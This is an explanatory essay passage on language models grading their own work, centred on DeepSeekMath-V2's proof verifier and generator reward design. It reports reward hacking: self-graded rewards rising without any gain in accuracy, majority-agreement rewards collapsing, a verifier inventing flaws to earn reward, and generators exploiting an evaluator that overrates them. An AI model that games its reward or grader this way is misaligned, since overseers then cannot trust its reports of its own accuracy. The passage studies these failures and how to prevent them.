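Models acting as evaluators also tend to favour their own outputs, as Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) and Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) found in work that Agolli cites. This preference is sometimes justified, since a strong model's answers may be better. It does harm when the model got the answer wrong, presumably because whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again.

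Such errors become more serious when the self-assessment determines what the model learns. When David Africa and Hans Ting (2025) tied a model's rewards to the grades it gave itself, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. A model can earn the full reward this way by giving the same wrong answer every time, and in their experiments the model's performance collapsed after prolonged training.

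An answer key prevents this. In STaR, a method Liu and van der Schaar describe, a model attempts problems and then trains only on the reasoning that led to the answer in the key. Bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, though, and the model then trains on that too. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, may have no final answer to compare with a key.

### A prover that learned to grade itself

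The AI company DeepSeek tried to teach a model to grade its own proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that when they asked a model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve its proofs after the verifier pointed out the flaws, so it was worse at finding its mistakes than at fixing them.

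To train the verifier, mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor gaps, and 0 for fatal errors. The closer the verifier's score was to the mathematicians', the more reward it earned. But it could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier described were real. After they added this check to the reward, the checking model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

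The generator, the model that writes the proofs, then had to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of the generator's analysis, from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. If the proof is worthless, the generator gets a reward of 0 for giving itself full marks and 0.24 for admitting the failure. If the proof is correct and the generator recognises this, the reward is 1. The generator therefore has an incentive to admit failure, but a much stronger one to write a good proof.

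This differs from the reward for agreement that Agolli criticises, because the generator's assessment has to match the verifier's score rather than the generator's own judgement of what it has just written. But a generator trained this way may also learn the verifier's mistakes, and its self-assessment would then not help catch them. As usual, training also rewards the generator for finding proofs that its evaluator overrates.

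To test the result, Shao and colleagues had the generator work on each of 31 olympiad problems in 32 separate runs, revising its proof in each run until it gave itself full marks or used up its attempts. The proof it scored highest was much better than the average one. But this comparison was made by the final verifier, which had in effect trained the generator, so their agreement is weak evidence. The contest results are more convincing because human experts graded them. With far more computation, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. The system also made a very large number of attempts, so the scores don't show how much of its success was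 due to self-assessment.

In the contest runs, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so the worker and the grader were separate only in training. The model started with 64 proofs for each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the most promising proofs, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. This is close to what Agolli recommends, because a negative assessment led to more work on a proof rather than simply eliminating it.

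As with the robot's two sensors, repeated checks help most when they fail independently. If each of 64 independent checks has only a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, the flaw will escape them all about once in 850 times. But if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw, all 64 checks can miss it. Requiring a proof to pass every check also means rejecting some sound proofs. If each check wrongly faults a sound proof 1% of the time, a sound proof will pass all 64 only about 53% of the time.

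Proofs would be a good place to look for the signal that Agolli's argument depends on, since experts can grade the reasoning and not just the result. A researcher could give a model misleading warnings about proofs that experts had graded, and see whether the model's internal confidence still distinguished the sound proofs from the flawed ones.

DeepSeek's model also counts against Rafiee and Sutton's claim that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without relying on external signals. During a contest run, nothing outside the model indicated whether a proof was right, yet it found real flaws in its own work. Even the much weaker Mistral model judged its trivia answers better than chance, though not its Winobias answers. The claim is more plausible if it is about where the ability comes from. Mathematicians scored the proofs used to train the verifier, which was then used to train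 the generator. In the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure replaced the mathematicians' scoring entirely, and its scores agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. But the models in that procedure had learned from the mathematicians' earlier scores.
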